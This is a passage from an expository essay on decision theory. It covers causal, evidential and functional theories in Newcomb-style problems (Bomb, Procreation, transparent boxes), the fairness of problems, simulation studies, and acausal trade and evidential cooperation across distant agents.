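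Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument from commitment. Causal and evidential agents would both bind themselves beforehand to taking only one of the transparent boxes if they could. They say that if it is rational to bind yourself to an act, it should also be rational to behave predictably as if you had. Schwarz answers that a person who has bound herself no longer makes a decision when she reaches the boxes, because she just carries out a plan. It may have been rational for her to bind herself, but this doesn't show that someone who is still free should choose the same act.

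They also argue from the value of information, where the evidentialist looks worst. She would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing the million, just as she would pay to avoid a test for Pollock's gene. Greene cites a principle from the economist Marc Fleurbaey and the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve that rules this out: if you know that you would favour the same option whatever you learned, you should choose it now. An evidentialist who will take both boxes whatever she sees should then take both without looking. Causal and functional agents don't need the blindfold, because causal agents take both boxes either way and functional agents leave the $1,000 whether the second box is closed or visibly full.

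### Bomb

In the transparent boxes problem, keeping to the policy costs you $1,000 and leaves you with $1 million. In MacAskill's main example in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the loss from keeping to the policy is as large as possible.

You must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left contains a live bomb, and you will burn slowly to death if you take that box. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated you to predict which you would choose. If she predicted Right, she put the bomb in Left, and if she predicted Left, she left both boxes empty. Her predictions were wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying she predicted you would take Right. You are happy and the only person left in the universe, and nobody will ever predict your choices again.

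Causal and evidential agents take Right and pay the $100. A functional agent takes Left, because if her function's output in this situation were "Left", the simulation's output would have been "Left" too, and there would almost certainly be no bomb. Let *L* be how bad burning to death would be, in dollars. Being disposed to take Left costs *L* divided by a trillion trillion on average, while being disposed to take Right costs almost exactly $100. Left is therefore the better disposition unless *L* is more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars.

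MacAskill thinks this recommendation is worse than any mistake causal or evidential decision theory makes. It violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: if you have no uncertainty about the state of the world or what each act would bring you, you should choose the act that brings you the most. He argues that we need expected utility to deal with uncertainty, and there is none here. He says we could restate the principle for cases of near certainty to answer the objection that nobody should be completely certain there is a bomb.

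Demski replies that we should judge the choice by the probabilities given in the problem, as they stand before you see the bomb. By those probabilities, people who would take Left do better than people who would take Right in all but one case in a trillion trillion. Objecting that you are in that one case is like calling an excellent bet foolish because it lost. Demski also thinks that a decision problem should explain how agents get into it, so that we can compare how each kind of agent fares overall. If the predictor were infallible, nobody who would take Left could see the bomb.

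The comparison with gambling overlooks that you can still take Right, whereas a gambler who has lost can't undo the bet. You are more like a gambler who has lost and can walk away without paying. If the bookmaker took bets only from people she expected to pay, you would face the same problem as the hitchhiker, and Demski's opponents would say you should walk away. His reply explains why functional decision theory recommends Left, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks that only the remaining outcomes matter.

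Another commenter on MacAskill's essay points out that the story doesn't specify what the simulation saw. Suppose it saw no bomb in Left. It would then have taken Left, since that was free, and if you see a bomb there, the predictor must have made her rare mistake. Your response to a bomb played no part in her prediction, so an updateless agent also takes Right.

If the simulation did see a bomb, you can't be sure that you aren't the simulation. A person who cares only about herself might reason that if she is the simulation, her choice makes no difference to her, because the simulation is about to end. If she is real, taking Left will kill her. She therefore takes Right. Updateless decision theory can't recommend this, because it ranks whole histories of the world, and a history doesn't specify which of several identical agents is "me". The commenter considers this a problem if the theory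 is meant for people, who plausibly have such selfish values, but sees no reason to give an AI those values. Someone replied that even a selfish person would want to bind herself to Left before opening her eyes. The commenter agreed, but added that the person could still say that she hadn't bound herself and that Right was now the rational choice.

A real person who expects to take Left and sees a bomb there should also suspect that she is wrong about the predictor. Suppose you value your life at $10 million, and that before looking you thought there was a small chance that the predictor was a fraud who put a bomb in Left half the time, regardless of what people would choose. If that chance was above one in 50,000, the risk of being disposed to take Left outweighs the $100, and even a functional agent takes Right. Nobody could be confident enough in a predictor to follow the theory and die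 in MacAskill's story. This makes the case less of a practical worry, but it doesn't answer the objection in principle, because the theory still recommends Left to anyone who does have that confidence.

### A choice that your father also faced

In Schwarz's Procreation example, where a man decides whether to have children, the policy's benefits depend on what somebody else did, whereas the agent in Bomb at least gives up her life for a policy of her own.

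Suppose that not existing is worth 0 to the man, existing with children 40, and existing without them 100. If his father didn't follow functional decision theory, the man would exist whatever the theory recommended. If *f* is the probability that his father did follow it, having children is worth 40 and not having them is worth (1 − *f*) × 100. A functional agent has children if *f* is above 60%, even though he is certain he exists. A causal agent in his position compares 40 with 100 and doesn't have children.

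Schwarz argues that functional agents consider more than the effects of their own dispositions. The man counts benefits that depended on his father's choice as reasons for his own choice.

A defender of the policy could answer that a family of causal agents would have died out before the man was born, so he wouldn't have been there to enjoy a childless life if his father had reasoned causally. This is true, but it makes the man's existence depend on his father's disposition, whereas the hitchhiker's survival depended on her own. Procreation therefore seems a stronger objection than Bomb to anyone who defends keeping to a policy because it serves the agent who has it. Someone who already cooperates with a twin on functional grounds is less likely to be troubled, since the benefits of that cooperation also come from another person's choice.

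### Two ways of keeping score

Yudkowsky and Soares often say that functional agents get more utility. Schwarz replies that it depends on how you measure success. If you compare two agents who face the same decision and have seen the same things, the causal agent does better. If you also count which decisions each kind of agent comes to face, the order reverses:

| | Once you know the prediction | Before the prediction |
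|---|---|---|
| Hitchhiker | Refusing to pay is better by $1,000 | A disposition to pay is better by $979,010 |
| Transparent boxes | Taking both is better by $1,000 | A disposition to take one is better by $979,010 |
| Bomb | Right saves your life for $100 | A disposition to take Left saves you almost $100 |

Schwarz grants that an engineer who wanted an agent to do well over its whole lifetime would use the right-hand column. But the engineer would also need to know what kind of world the agent would enter. If someone there gives functional agents only bad options, it would be better to build a different kind of agent.

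MacAskill makes a related complaint that Yudkowsky and Soares's paper uses "more utility" in several senses, including what agents earn over a lifetime, what they would earn if they faced one problem repeatedly and what they would earn in other worlds. When Yudkowsky and Soares ask which theory you would want a beloved daughter to follow, he answers that it depends on what she will face and on what you know. You might hope that she would take only the closed box if you couldn't see what was in it, but you would hope that she would take both boxes if you could. He adds that the best procedure for a human being would be a set of rough rules rather than any of these theories, because nobody has time to carry out the theories' calculations. A good chess player similarly relies on maxims about rooks and bishops, although only checkmate wins the game.

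MacAskill's proposal, global causal decision theory, evaluates acts, characters and rules separately, each by its effects. On this view, defecting can be the right act in a prisoner's dilemma even though the right sort of person to be is someone who cooperates, if others can tell what sort of person you are. The same goes for the hitchhiker. Demski objects that this only describes the conflict more carefully. He thinks the best procedures should lead to the best policies, and the best policies to the best acts. He counts it against causal decision theory that it would often recommend adopting some other procedure. A causal theorist need not accept that the best procedures should lead to the best acts, since she can admire a character for its effects and still think it leads to a mistaken act.

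Demski defines "more utility" precisely, as higher expected utility for a policy according to the probabilities you had at the start of the problem. MacAskill objects that this ignores what people learn. Suppose you expected to prefer an avocado sandwich, but after tasting both you find that you like hummus more. You should obviously have the hummus, even though your earlier probabilities favoured avocado. Demski answers that a policy says what to do after each observation. "Take whichever you turn out to like more" has higher expected utility than "take avocado" even by your earlier probabilities, so the definition also recommends the hummus. It departs from ordinary updating only in cases such as Bomb and the transparent boxes, where someone has acted on a prediction of your response.

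### Which problems are fair

No theory does best in every possible game, because somebody can always design a game that punishes its followers. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore claim success only in "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the problem at hand. Greene compares unfair problems to a drug trial in which someone poisons all the patients who receive the real drug. The patients on the placebo would do better, but the trial would not measure how well the drug treats the disease.

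Schwarz challenges the idea with a game called Newcomb's Revenge. You again face a clear box containing $1,000 and a closed one, but the predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she thinks you would take *both* boxes in the original Newcomb's problem. Everyone, including functional agents, takes both boxes in the Revenge game. Those who would two-box in the original game leave with $1,001,000, and those who would one-box leave with $1,000. Schwarz sees no reason to think this game is less fair than the original or that you are less likely to face it.

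The Revenge game is unfair by Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, since the money depends on what you would do in a different game. It does seem to differ from Newcomb's problem, where you can get the million by predictably making a certain choice in that same problem, because nothing you could do in the Revenge game would satisfy its predictor. Still, the boundary between fair and unfair problems is hard to draw. A hitchhiker left in the desert dies because of what she would have done in the city, which she never reaches. Her problem counts as fair only if "the problem at hand" includes everything she might have observed.

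Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they can't yet define fairness precisely. They imagine a game that punishes anyone who acts like a copy of a particular functional agent. That agent always loses, while a causal agent may win, even though the punishment depends only on what people do. A fair comparison would make the causal agent play against a copy of herself, but they have no general method for translating games this way.

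A commenter on Schwarz's post makes a more practical case for one-boxing, arguing that people constantly decide whether to trust us based on what they can tell about our character, and that hardly anyone rewards us for being untrustworthy. Schwarz replies that such cases may be common if people care only about money or prison years, but that real people also care about integrity, reputation and one another. Those concerns can lead a causal agent to be trustworthy too.

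### Simulated populations

Topper hoped to settle the matter by experiment rather than philosophical argument. In one simulation, 3,000 agents, half causal and half functional, repeatedly faced transparent boxes with prizes of 1,000 and 10,000 and a predictor that was right 99% of the time. Successful agents were more likely to reproduce, unsuccessful ones were more likely to die, and a few changed type at random. Functional agents soon took over, within 200 generations even when all the agents started out causal.

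If *p* is the predictor's accuracy, the disposition to take one box earns more when

(2*p* − 1) × large prize > *p* × small prize.

With Topper's prizes, *p* only needs to be above about 53% for the inequality to hold. Where it fails, functional agents also take both boxes, and the two kinds of agent earn the same. Topper then ran six simulations with random prizes and accuracies. Functional agents quickly took over in three of them, and the lowest accuracy among those three was about 69%.

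Topper also simulated a prisoner's dilemma, starting with equal numbers of functional agents, unconditional cooperators and defectors. The defectors behaved as causal agents would. Each player received a signal of the other's type that was right 90% of the time. Players got 7 points each if both cooperated and 4 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the cooperator got 1. Functional agents cooperated only when the signal indicated another functional agent. In the first generation they averaged 6.8 points, compared with 6.1 for defectors and 3.1 for cooperators, and they later dominated the population. When the signal was right 60% of the time or less, functional agents always defected and lost their advantage.

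These results depend on Topper's assumptions that other players and predictors can partly read an agent, that each agent keeps its theory for life, and that reproduction depends on total earnings. The simulations therefore measure success before the prediction is made, and no causal theorist denies that one-boxers earn more by that measure. In the prisoner's dilemma, the signal also identifies an agent's type, not its choice, so players treat one another differently according to which theory they follow. This isn't a fair test by Greene's standard. Any agents that recognized and cooperated with their own kind would have had the same advantage, whatever their reasoning.

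Topper argues that partial readability is a realistic assumption, since people's faces and manner reveal some of their intentions, and AI systems might one day read each other's code. Partial readability would make a trustworthy disposition valuable, but it wouldn't settle whether an agent who had already reached the city should pay.

A more recent experiment used a learning agent. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a program based on infra-Bayesianism, an approach for agents who can't assign probabilities to everything they are unsure about. Such an agent chooses the policy whose worst-case expected payoff is highest. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the clear box holds $1 and the closed one $10 or nothing. The agent chooses a probability of taking one box, and the predictor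 reads that probability and makes a forecast with accuracy *a*. Compared with always taking both, always taking one box gains the agent

10 × (2*a* − 1) − 1

dollars on average, which is positive when *a* is above 55%. The program took one box above that figure and both below it.

Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn and no worst case to guard against. It maximized its expected payoff over policies. The program passed the agent's policy to the simulated environment before the environment determined the payoff. A causal agent that could choose a policy at that stage would also choose one box, because its choice would affect the prediction. The $10 box was closed, so the experiment doesn't show whether the agent would have kept to its policy after seeing inside.

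### Loyalty to an earlier self

Several philosophers defended keeping to a policy long before functional decision theory existed. David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is rational to act on it later. Greene restates this as the principle that if following a plan was the best option at some earlier time, you should now do what the plan requires. It is difficult to say which earlier time should count, because the best plan in Newcomb's problem is to take one box before the prediction is made, but to take both immediately afterward.

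By 1993 Gauthier had moved to a weaker view, that you should keep to a plan only if doing so leaves you better off than if you had never committed to it. This condition separates cases that functional decision theory treats alike. A hitchhiker who pays is much better off than if she had never been committed to paying, so she should pay. Someone who takes Left in Bomb burns to death, whereas without the commitment she would have lost $100, so she should take Right. Someone in counterfactual mugging should also refuse to pay once the coin has landed tails.

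Many people would probably agree with Gauthier's later view about when to abandon a plan. But an accurate predictor will know that you abandon plans when they turn out badly. In Bomb, she will foresee that you would take Right on seeing the bomb, so you will almost always have to pay the $100. In counterfactual mugging, you will almost never get the $10,000. Under Gauthier's later view, you therefore lose some of the advantage of having a policy, but you never have to do something that leaves you worse off than if you had made no commitment.

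Edward McClennen's "resolute chooser" keeps to plans she has actually made. If she resolved in the desert to pay the driver, she pays in the city because she resolved to. Greene objects that she does no better than a causal agent if she learns of the problem only after the prediction. This is what happens in the usual version of Newcomb's problem, so she has made no resolution and takes both boxes.

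Christopher Meacham's "cohesive" decision theory (2010) removes the need for a warning. You should do what you *would* have bound yourself to do, judged by the beliefs you would have had before you had any evidence at all. If P₀ stands for those beliefs and C for a complete strategy covering every decision you might face, you choose the C that maximizes

sum over W of P₀(W if C) × U(W),

where W is a possible world. Meacham leaves it open whether to read the "if" causally or evidentially. Greene argues that only the causal reading gives the right answer about smoking, since binding yourself not to smoke does nothing to prevent the lesion.

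On the causal reading, binding yourself to take one box in Newcomb's problem helps only if the prediction hasn't happened yet. If it took place at noon on July 1, 2017, your choice depends on the probability you would have assigned, with no evidence at all, to living before that moment. Against a nearly perfect predictor, you should take one box only if that probability is above one in a thousand. It is hard to see what could determine it. Under functional decision theory, you don't need this probability, because you consider what depends on your decision function, not where you are in time.

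Greene prefers to judge decision theories by their results, as Thomas Schelling did with coordination games. If two people in separate rooms win a prize if they name the same side of a coin, they do much better by both saying "heads" than by choosing at random, although no axiom of rational choice favours heads. Greene proposes to compare decision theories as a trial compares medicines, by stipulating that the agents' beliefs are accurate, varying only the theory they follow, and measuring how well they do on average. The dispute over Newcomb's problem then becomes one about what to vary. Taking both boxes does better if you vary the act and hold the prediction fixed, but one-boxing does better if you vary the theory. The reason is purely causal, since the theory a person follows affects the prediction.

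This makes one-boxing compatible with much of what motivates causal decision theory, but it doesn't extend to every prediction. If the predictor made her forecast before you were born, your theory can't have affected it. Greene says that an experiment on such a case would test whatever produced you, not your rationality. Procreation falls outside the trial for the same reason, and so does Bomb if its predictor died before you were born. Independent twins are also a problem, because changing one twin's theory has no effect on the other. Greene concludes that none of the theories of Gauthier, McClennen and Meacham is entirely satisfactory.

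One can also defend paying the driver without claiming that it is the rational act. On this view, decision theory determines what is best from now on, and a separate principle of loyalty requires you to do what your earlier self would have wanted to bind you to. The hitchhiker admits that she would be better off keeping the $1,000, but pays because her earlier self, stranded in the desert, needed her to. People do something similar when they get up early because they promised themselves the night before.

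Loyalty of this kind requires mostly the same acts as functional decision theory, including taking Left in Bomb. The loyal agent doesn't have to call that choice rational, but she still has to work out what it would have been best to commit to, and why a commitment she never made should bind her. If she answers that she simply cares about being loyal, her payoffs have changed, as Twinky's did when she came to care about her clone. A causal agent who cared as much about loyalty would also pay the driver.

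## Trade with future and distant agents

The hitchhiker and her driver can talk and exchange a promise, but agents who live in different centuries, or too far apart for any signal to pass between them, can't. Acausal trade is mutual benefit between agents who can't affect each other, where each acts on a prediction of the other or on their similarity to each other.

Suppose Ana wants there to be gardens and lives on a rocky planet, where she can make either one garden or ten statues. Boris wants there to be statues and lives on a fertile planet, where he can make either one statue or ten gardens. If each makes what they want themselves, there will be one garden and one statue. If each makes what the other wants, there will be ten of each. The trade needs three things:

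- **Gains for both sides.** Each must be able to do more for the other's aims than it costs their own, and each must care about a place they will never visit. If Boris only wanted statues he could look at, Ana would have nothing to offer him.
- **Knowledge.** Ana must have good reason to think that someone like Boris exists, and she must know roughly what he wants.
- **A link between the choices.** If Boris would make gardens whatever Ana did, she should make a garden too.

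Two agents' decisions can be linked because the agents are alike, as with twins, or because they predict each other. Prediction seems to lead to a regress, because Ana has to work out what Boris will do, which depends on what he thinks she will do. Programs that read each other's code can avoid this regress if each cooperates when it can prove that the other will, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains why such a proof exists. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, says roughly that if you can prove that a statement is true if it is provable, you can prove the statement. Take the statement "both programs cooperate". If it had a proof, each program would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. By Löb's theorem, it therefore has a proof, and both cooperate. A program that defects can't exploit them. Duclaux and colleagues have since verified this kind of cooperation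 in the proof checker Lean.

A trader who relies on prediction wants to know as much as possible about her partner. *Evidential cooperation in large worlds potential objections* notes that such knowledge seems to hurt a trader who relies on being similar to her partner, and suggests that the two cases involve different kinds of knowledge. This seems right, because learning what Boris wants helps Ana in both cases, but once she learns what he has chosen, her own choice is no longer evidence about his.

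### A chain of selfish generations

When one agent lives later than the other, the later one has already received the benefit when it decides whether to reciprocate, like Parfit's hitchhiker once he has reached the city. The later agent can reciprocate by doing something the earlier one wanted done in the future, such as finishing a cathedral she began, but it can't improve her life. People who care only about their own lives might still gain from a chain in which everyone helps whoever comes next.

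Suppose each generation can give up 1 unit so that the next generation receives 3. Each cares only about its own total, and none can benefit the generation before it. If every generation gives, each one after the first ends up 2 units better off than if none did.

An agent who follows causal decision theory doesn't pay, because paying leaves her 1 worse off and can't change whether her predecessor paid. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma she would cooperate to keep her partner cooperating, but here the agents she helps can't help her in return.

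An evidential agent might pay if she doesn't know what her predecessor did. Let *a* be the probability that her predecessor paid if she herself pays, and *b* the probability if she doesn't. Paying is better when

3 × (*a* − *b*) > 1.

If her predecessor is 80% likely to have made the same choice as her, *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.2, so paying gains her 0.8 on average. But a generation usually knows what it inherited. Once she has seen whether she received the 3, *a* and *b* are equal and she keeps her 1. Every generation of evidential agents does the same, so none of them receives the 3.

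An updateless agent follows the policy that would have been best before she saw what her predecessor did. Let *q* be the probability that her predecessor's choice is linked to hers, and suppose that unlinked generations never pay. A policy of paying then brings her 3*q* − 1 on average, so she pays if *q* is above one third, even after seeing what she inherited. A functional agent reasons the same way about the output of her decision function.

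The policy also has to cover the case where she inherited nothing. Paying only if your predecessor paid does badly in a long chain, even though it sounds fair. Suppose each generation has a 5% chance of failing to pay for some unrelated reason. If the others pay regardless of what they inherited, the twentieth generation has a 95% chance of receiving the 3. If they pay only when their predecessors did, one failure ends the chain, and the twentieth generation's chance falls to about 38%. Refusing to pay also wouldn't punish the generation that failed, because the whole loss would fall on the next one.

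### The generation with no predecessor

The first generation pays 1 and receives nothing. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) shows how this can make cooperation fail along the whole chain. In its donation ladder game, each person on a long list can give the next person $5 or keep $2. They reason alike and can't communicate. If they don't know their positions, each probably has a predecessor who will make the same choice, so they should all give.

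If they do know their positions, No. 1 knows she has no predecessor and keeps the $2. No. 2 can foresee this, so her choice gives her no evidence about No. 1's, and she keeps her $2 as well. No. 3 can foresee what No. 2 will do, and so on down the list. This happens even if nobody sees anyone else's choice.

Oesterheld suggests that people further down might avoid the problem by not thinking about what No. 1 will do. No. 42 could instead reason that No. 41 is in almost the same position as she is. This might work for people with limited patience, but it is odd advice for a rational agent, because she would have to ignore an argument she could easily follow.

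Updateless agents avoid the unravelling if they choose a policy before knowing their positions. With ten generations, there are nine payments, each with a net gain of 2, so the average gain is 1.8 per generation. This makes the policy worthwhile despite a one-in-ten chance of coming first and losing 1.

It is less clear that this gives a *selfish* first generation a reason to pay. In counterfactual mugging, the person who hands over $100 would herself have received $10,000 if the coin had landed heads. The first generation's payment benefits only other people, unless its members could somehow have been born later. To justify paying, they have to judge policies without favouring their own position. If they refuse, the second generation can refuse on the same grounds, and the chain of payments breaks down again.

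*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) discusses a case with the same numbers. An experimenter wakes Sleeping Beauty on Monday, gives her a drug that erases her memory of the day, and wakes her again on Tuesday. Without knowing which day it is, she must decide whether to give up one chocolate on Monday so that she can have three on Tuesday. If she gives one up each time she wakes, she loses two chocolates and gains three. But if each waking self is selfish, the Monday self loses a chocolate to benefit someone she regards as a stranger.

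Armstrong points out that a common ancestor who cared about all the agents would want them all to cooperate, even though a causal agent among them would see no reason to. In a family, this could be a founder who teaches her children to cooperate. Agents without a founder can sometimes rely on what Armstrong calls a self-confirming linking, a belief about how their choices are related that comes true if they both hold it. In the prisoner's dilemma, "we will choose alike" is self-confirming. "We will choose differently" isn't, because two players who believed it would both defect. However, "we will choose independently" is also self-confirming, so a causal agent can believe it without making a mistake.

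Real generations, like other agents who can help only in one direction, rarely know that they are the first. In another of Oesterheld's examples, an advanced civilisation could easily destroy a primitive one and take its resources, and the primitive one has nothing to offer in return for being spared. But the advanced civilisation's leaders don't know whether a still more powerful civilisation exists. If such a civilisation would reason as they do, sparing the primitive one is evidence that the more powerful one would spare them. A civilisation that knew it was the most powerful would be in the first generation's position.

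### Evidential cooperation in large worlds

Oesterheld argues that people on Earth are already in a position to trade with agents they will never meet. The original name for the idea was multiverse-wide superrationality, but most writers now call it evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). It is the proposal to take the values of similar but unreachable agents into account, as evidence that they do the same for ours. The argument is as follows:

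1. The universe is probably so large that it contains a vast number of civilisations beyond our reach.
2. Some of their members think about cooperation much as we do but have different values. A decision theory tells an agent how to pursue her goals, not which goals to have, so agents with very different goals can share one.
3. Some of these agents care about what happens in our part of the universe, and we can sometimes do a lot for their values at little cost to our own.
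4. If we do so, this is evidence that agents who reason like us are doing the same for our values elsewhere.

Suppose you care only about reducing suffering, and there is very little left where you live. You can reduce it by one more unit, or create 100 units of art, science and happiness, which you don't value but others do. Somewhere else, an art lover surrounded by masterpieces could relieve a great deal of suffering while giving up little art. If she reasons as you do, your choice is evidence about hers, and you would both do better if each helped the other's cause.

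Oesterheld works out how much weight an agent should give other agents' values in a simple case with *n* agents whose choices match perfectly. Each can produce *x* units of value for herself or *y* units for each of *k* agents picked at random. If they all help others, each agent has a *k*/*n* chance of benefiting from each of the *n* choices, so she can expect *k* × *y* units. If they all help themselves, she gets *x*. She should therefore help others whenever *k* × *y* is greater than *x*, which gives her own values no priority.

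Cooperation can benefit you even if the agents you help can't help you in return. In a circle of six people who can each give $5 to the person on their left or keep $2, nobody can repay the person who gave to them, but similar players all do better by giving. You have reason to give as long as your giving is evidence that the person on your right gives too.

This does not let someone called Dennis decide that the rational policy is "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis", because the others have no reason to care about Dennis in particular. If he makes an exception for himself, this is evidence that Dana is making one for Dana. Pretending to cooperate gains him nothing for the same reason. A convincing pretence can earn real rewards in ordinary cooperation, but here it is only evidence that others are pretending too.

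One exclusion is safe, according to Oesterheld. You needn't help agents who would never cooperate on these grounds, since every agent who does cooperate can make the same exclusion without losing anything. Those who remain must

- care about the state of the world and not only about their own acts or experiences,
- care about parts of the universe they can't reach,
- have values that others can discover,
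- be in a position where others can promote those values,
- gain more from the whole arrangement than they lose by taking part.

Oesterheld's practical advice is mostly indirect because we know so little about what distant agents value. He recommends promoting ordinary cooperation, moral pluralism and moral reflection, which many different agents would probably welcome. He advises people to be wary of campaigning for their own values at the expense of others', because doing so is evidence that other agents are doing the same, and the efforts may cancel out. Perhaps most importantly, he wants people to make sure that their descendants, including superintelligent AI systems, reason well about decision theory, since those descendants will be better at working out what distant agents want. The argument has few implications on Earth, because we usually have much better evidence about what other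 people will do than our own choices provide.

Someone who accepts only causal decision theory can ignore trade with distant civilisations, since even binding herself to cooperate would have no effect on them.

### Choosing a bargain without talking

Oesterheld's agents all face the same choice. When their situations differ, "cooperate" no longer picks out a single act. Oesterheld gives an example with three cake lovers who reason alike but can't communicate. The first has one strawberry cake and one vanilla cake and likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry. The second has three vanilla cakes and likes strawberry four times as much. The third has one strawberry cake and likes both flavours equally. Each can send cake to the others. If we count a player's less preferred flavour as worth 1 per cake, and either flavour as worth 1 to the third player, some possible results are:

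| | First player | Second player | Third player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody sends anything | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| First gets 1 strawberry and 2 vanilla, second 1 strawberry, third 2 vanilla | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| First gets 2.75 vanilla, second 2 strawberry, third 1.25 vanilla | 5.5 | 8 | 1.25 |
| First gets all the vanilla, second all the strawberry | 8 | 8 | 0 |

Both middle plans leave every player better off than keeping their own cake, but the third player prefers a different plan from the other two. If the players aim at different plans, some may send away cake and get little back.

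Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, treats this as a bargaining problem. Players must agree on one of many possible compromises, and a "disagreement point" specifies what each gets if they don't. Treutlein shows that all the cooperators must maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's values to reach an outcome where nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off.

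Suppose two agents each give their own values twice as much weight as the other's. Each refuses to give up 1 unit so that the other can gain 1.5. If both had accepted, each would have gained half a unit, so their bias towards their own values left them both worse off.

This result doesn't determine the weights. A natural method is to put everyone's values on a common scale, say from 0 for no cake to 1 for all six cakes, and maximise the total. In the cake example, this selects the last plan in the table, which leaves the third player with nothing although she started with a cake. Treutlein rejects such methods because they can make someone worse off than she would be without a compromise.

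Treutlein suggests the Nash bargaining solution instead, which maximises the *product* of everyone's gains over the disagreement point. With the cakes, this gives the players about 4.8, 6.7 and 1.9. Nobody can end up worse off than at the disagreement point, and the result doesn't depend on the scale used for each player's values. Since the players can't negotiate, the solution would have to work as a focal point, as "heads" does for two people trying to name the same side of a coin.

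### How much there is to gain

In Treutlein's full model, players are also unsure about one another. Each player has a type, which covers both her values and what she is able to do. The model assumes that each player's contribution to your values simply adds to the others', which would suit someone who cares about total wellbeing across the universe but not someone who cares about the average. A player of type *t* then expects

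own contribution + (*n* − 1) × sum over types *s* of P(*s* | *t*) × (what a player of type *s* does for *t*'s values),

where *n* is the number of players and P(*s* | *t*) is how likely she thinks it is that another player has type *s*. When *n* is very large, what she does for her own values in her own region hardly matters to the total. Her choice matters to her mostly as evidence about everyone else's.

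Compromising therefore benefits her if she expects to gain more from players of other types than she expects to lose when players of her own type compromise too. Suppose there are two types, and a player who compromises gives up 1 unit of value by her own standards and gives the other type 3 units by theirs. If *p* is the probability that another player has the other type, she gains when 3*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, that is, when *p* is above one quarter. If she is sure that everyone shares her values, *p* is zero and she has nobody to trade with.

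The gains can shrink quickly as *p* falls. Suppose every player has one unit of resources, and a fraction *x* of it spent on someone's values is worth √*x* to them. A player can then expect 1 − *p* from each of the others if nobody compromises, and √(*p*² + (1 − *p*)²) under the best symmetric compromise.

| Probability that another player has the other type | Share of resources each player gives to the other type | Gain over no compromise |
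|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41% |
| 25% | 10% | 5.4% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

As the other type becomes less likely, you expect to meet fewer players who could help you, and each also gives you less. Treutlein, following Armstrong, calls this a "double decrease". The gains fall more slowly if returns diminish faster, as they do when value grows with the logarithm of resources.

Treutlein uses Spohn's concept of a "dependency equilibrium" to show that such compromises can be stable among players who treat their choices as evidence. In a dependency equilibrium, the players' choices may be correlated, and each player's act is the best one given what it implies about the others. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is one example, but so is every outcome that all players prefer to the ordinary equilibrium in which each ignores the others, so the concept doesn't help players choose between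 bargains. The "embedded equilibrium" in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* is similar, but starts from the agents' actual similarity.

A group within the compromise may also do better by leaving it and cooperating only among themselves, and the Nash solution doesn't always prevent this. Treutlein proves that some stable bargain always exists if each group expects the worst from those outside it, short of deliberate threats. If a group instead expects outsiders to go back to ignoring everyone else, there may be no stable bargain. Two players who cooperate can also leave a third worse off than if nobody had cooperated. The disagreement point therefore matters a great deal, but it is hard to say what it should be when there is no actual negotiation to break down.

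### Unknown values and weak links

One objection to ECL is that we have no idea what aliens want. Yudkowsky has argued that human values are fragile, so that an AI that learned all of them except our dislike of boredom might fill the future with one pleasant experience repeated forever. If so, our attempts to help distant agents could easily miss what they care about. Oesterheld replies that such a future would be boring but still much better than one full of suffering, so partial knowledge is worth something. People often help each other without fully knowing each other's values. We can also guess that evolution gave many agents some concerns like ours, and leave the details to better-informed descendants. This is a fair reply to the claim that we can know nothing, but it means ECL gives us little specific guidance now.

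Another objection is that few distant agents are anything like our twins. Oesterheld agrees but thinks the sheer number of distant agents makes up for it. If our cooperating makes each of a billion agents one percentage point more likely to cooperate, we can expect ten million more cooperators, no matter how many other agents never cooperate.

Some agents might even tend to do the opposite of what we do, but there is a limit to how common this can be, because if A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always do the same thing. Oesterheld also sees little reason for evolution to produce agents who reason about cooperation as we do and then reverse the conclusion.

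But large numbers don't help if our choices are linked mostly to those of agents who *share* our values. Their cooperation costs us something, because they stop promoting what we want. Suppose again that there are two equally common sets of values, and that compromising costs your own values 1 and gives the others 3. Let *s* be how much your cooperating raises the probability that an agent with your values cooperates, and *o* how much it raises the probability for an agent with the other values. Cooperating is better when

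3 × *o* > *s*.

Dividing both *s* and *o* by a thousand doesn't change the answer, so weak links alone don't rule out cooperation. But if *s* is ten times *o*, you should keep to your own values, however many agents there are.

In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) argues that agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with others, and doubts that ECL should guide what humans or early AI systems do. *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, which draws on a 2023 draft, similarly argues that ECL shouldn't change which causes people work on. Its author now prefers an earlier version of the argument by DiGiovanni.

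Oesterheld's argument that values and decision theories are independent is only a partial answer. It shows that agents with other values *can* reason as we do, but not that their choices are as closely linked to ours as those of agents who also share our goals. But when you can give up 1 unit to provide 100, as in the example of suffering and art, *o* needs to be only a hundredth of *s*. ECL therefore looks most plausible as a reason to do other agents very large favours that require very small sacrifices. Nobody knows how to measure *s* or *o*, and a functional agent would also have to work out which distant agents compute her decision function.

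Interest in the topic seems to have declined. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which hosted some of the original research, published or collected work on it in 2017, 2018 and every year from 2023 to 2025. CLR's *Overview* states that ECL is not currently one of its research priorities.

### Whether a powerful AI would repay humanity

Some people hope that acausal trade would protect humanity from an AI that didn't share human values. In the stock example, people build a superintelligent AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. Because they created it, perhaps the AI would leave them a share of the universe if it followed functional decision theory, just as a hitchhiker who follows that theory pays her driver.

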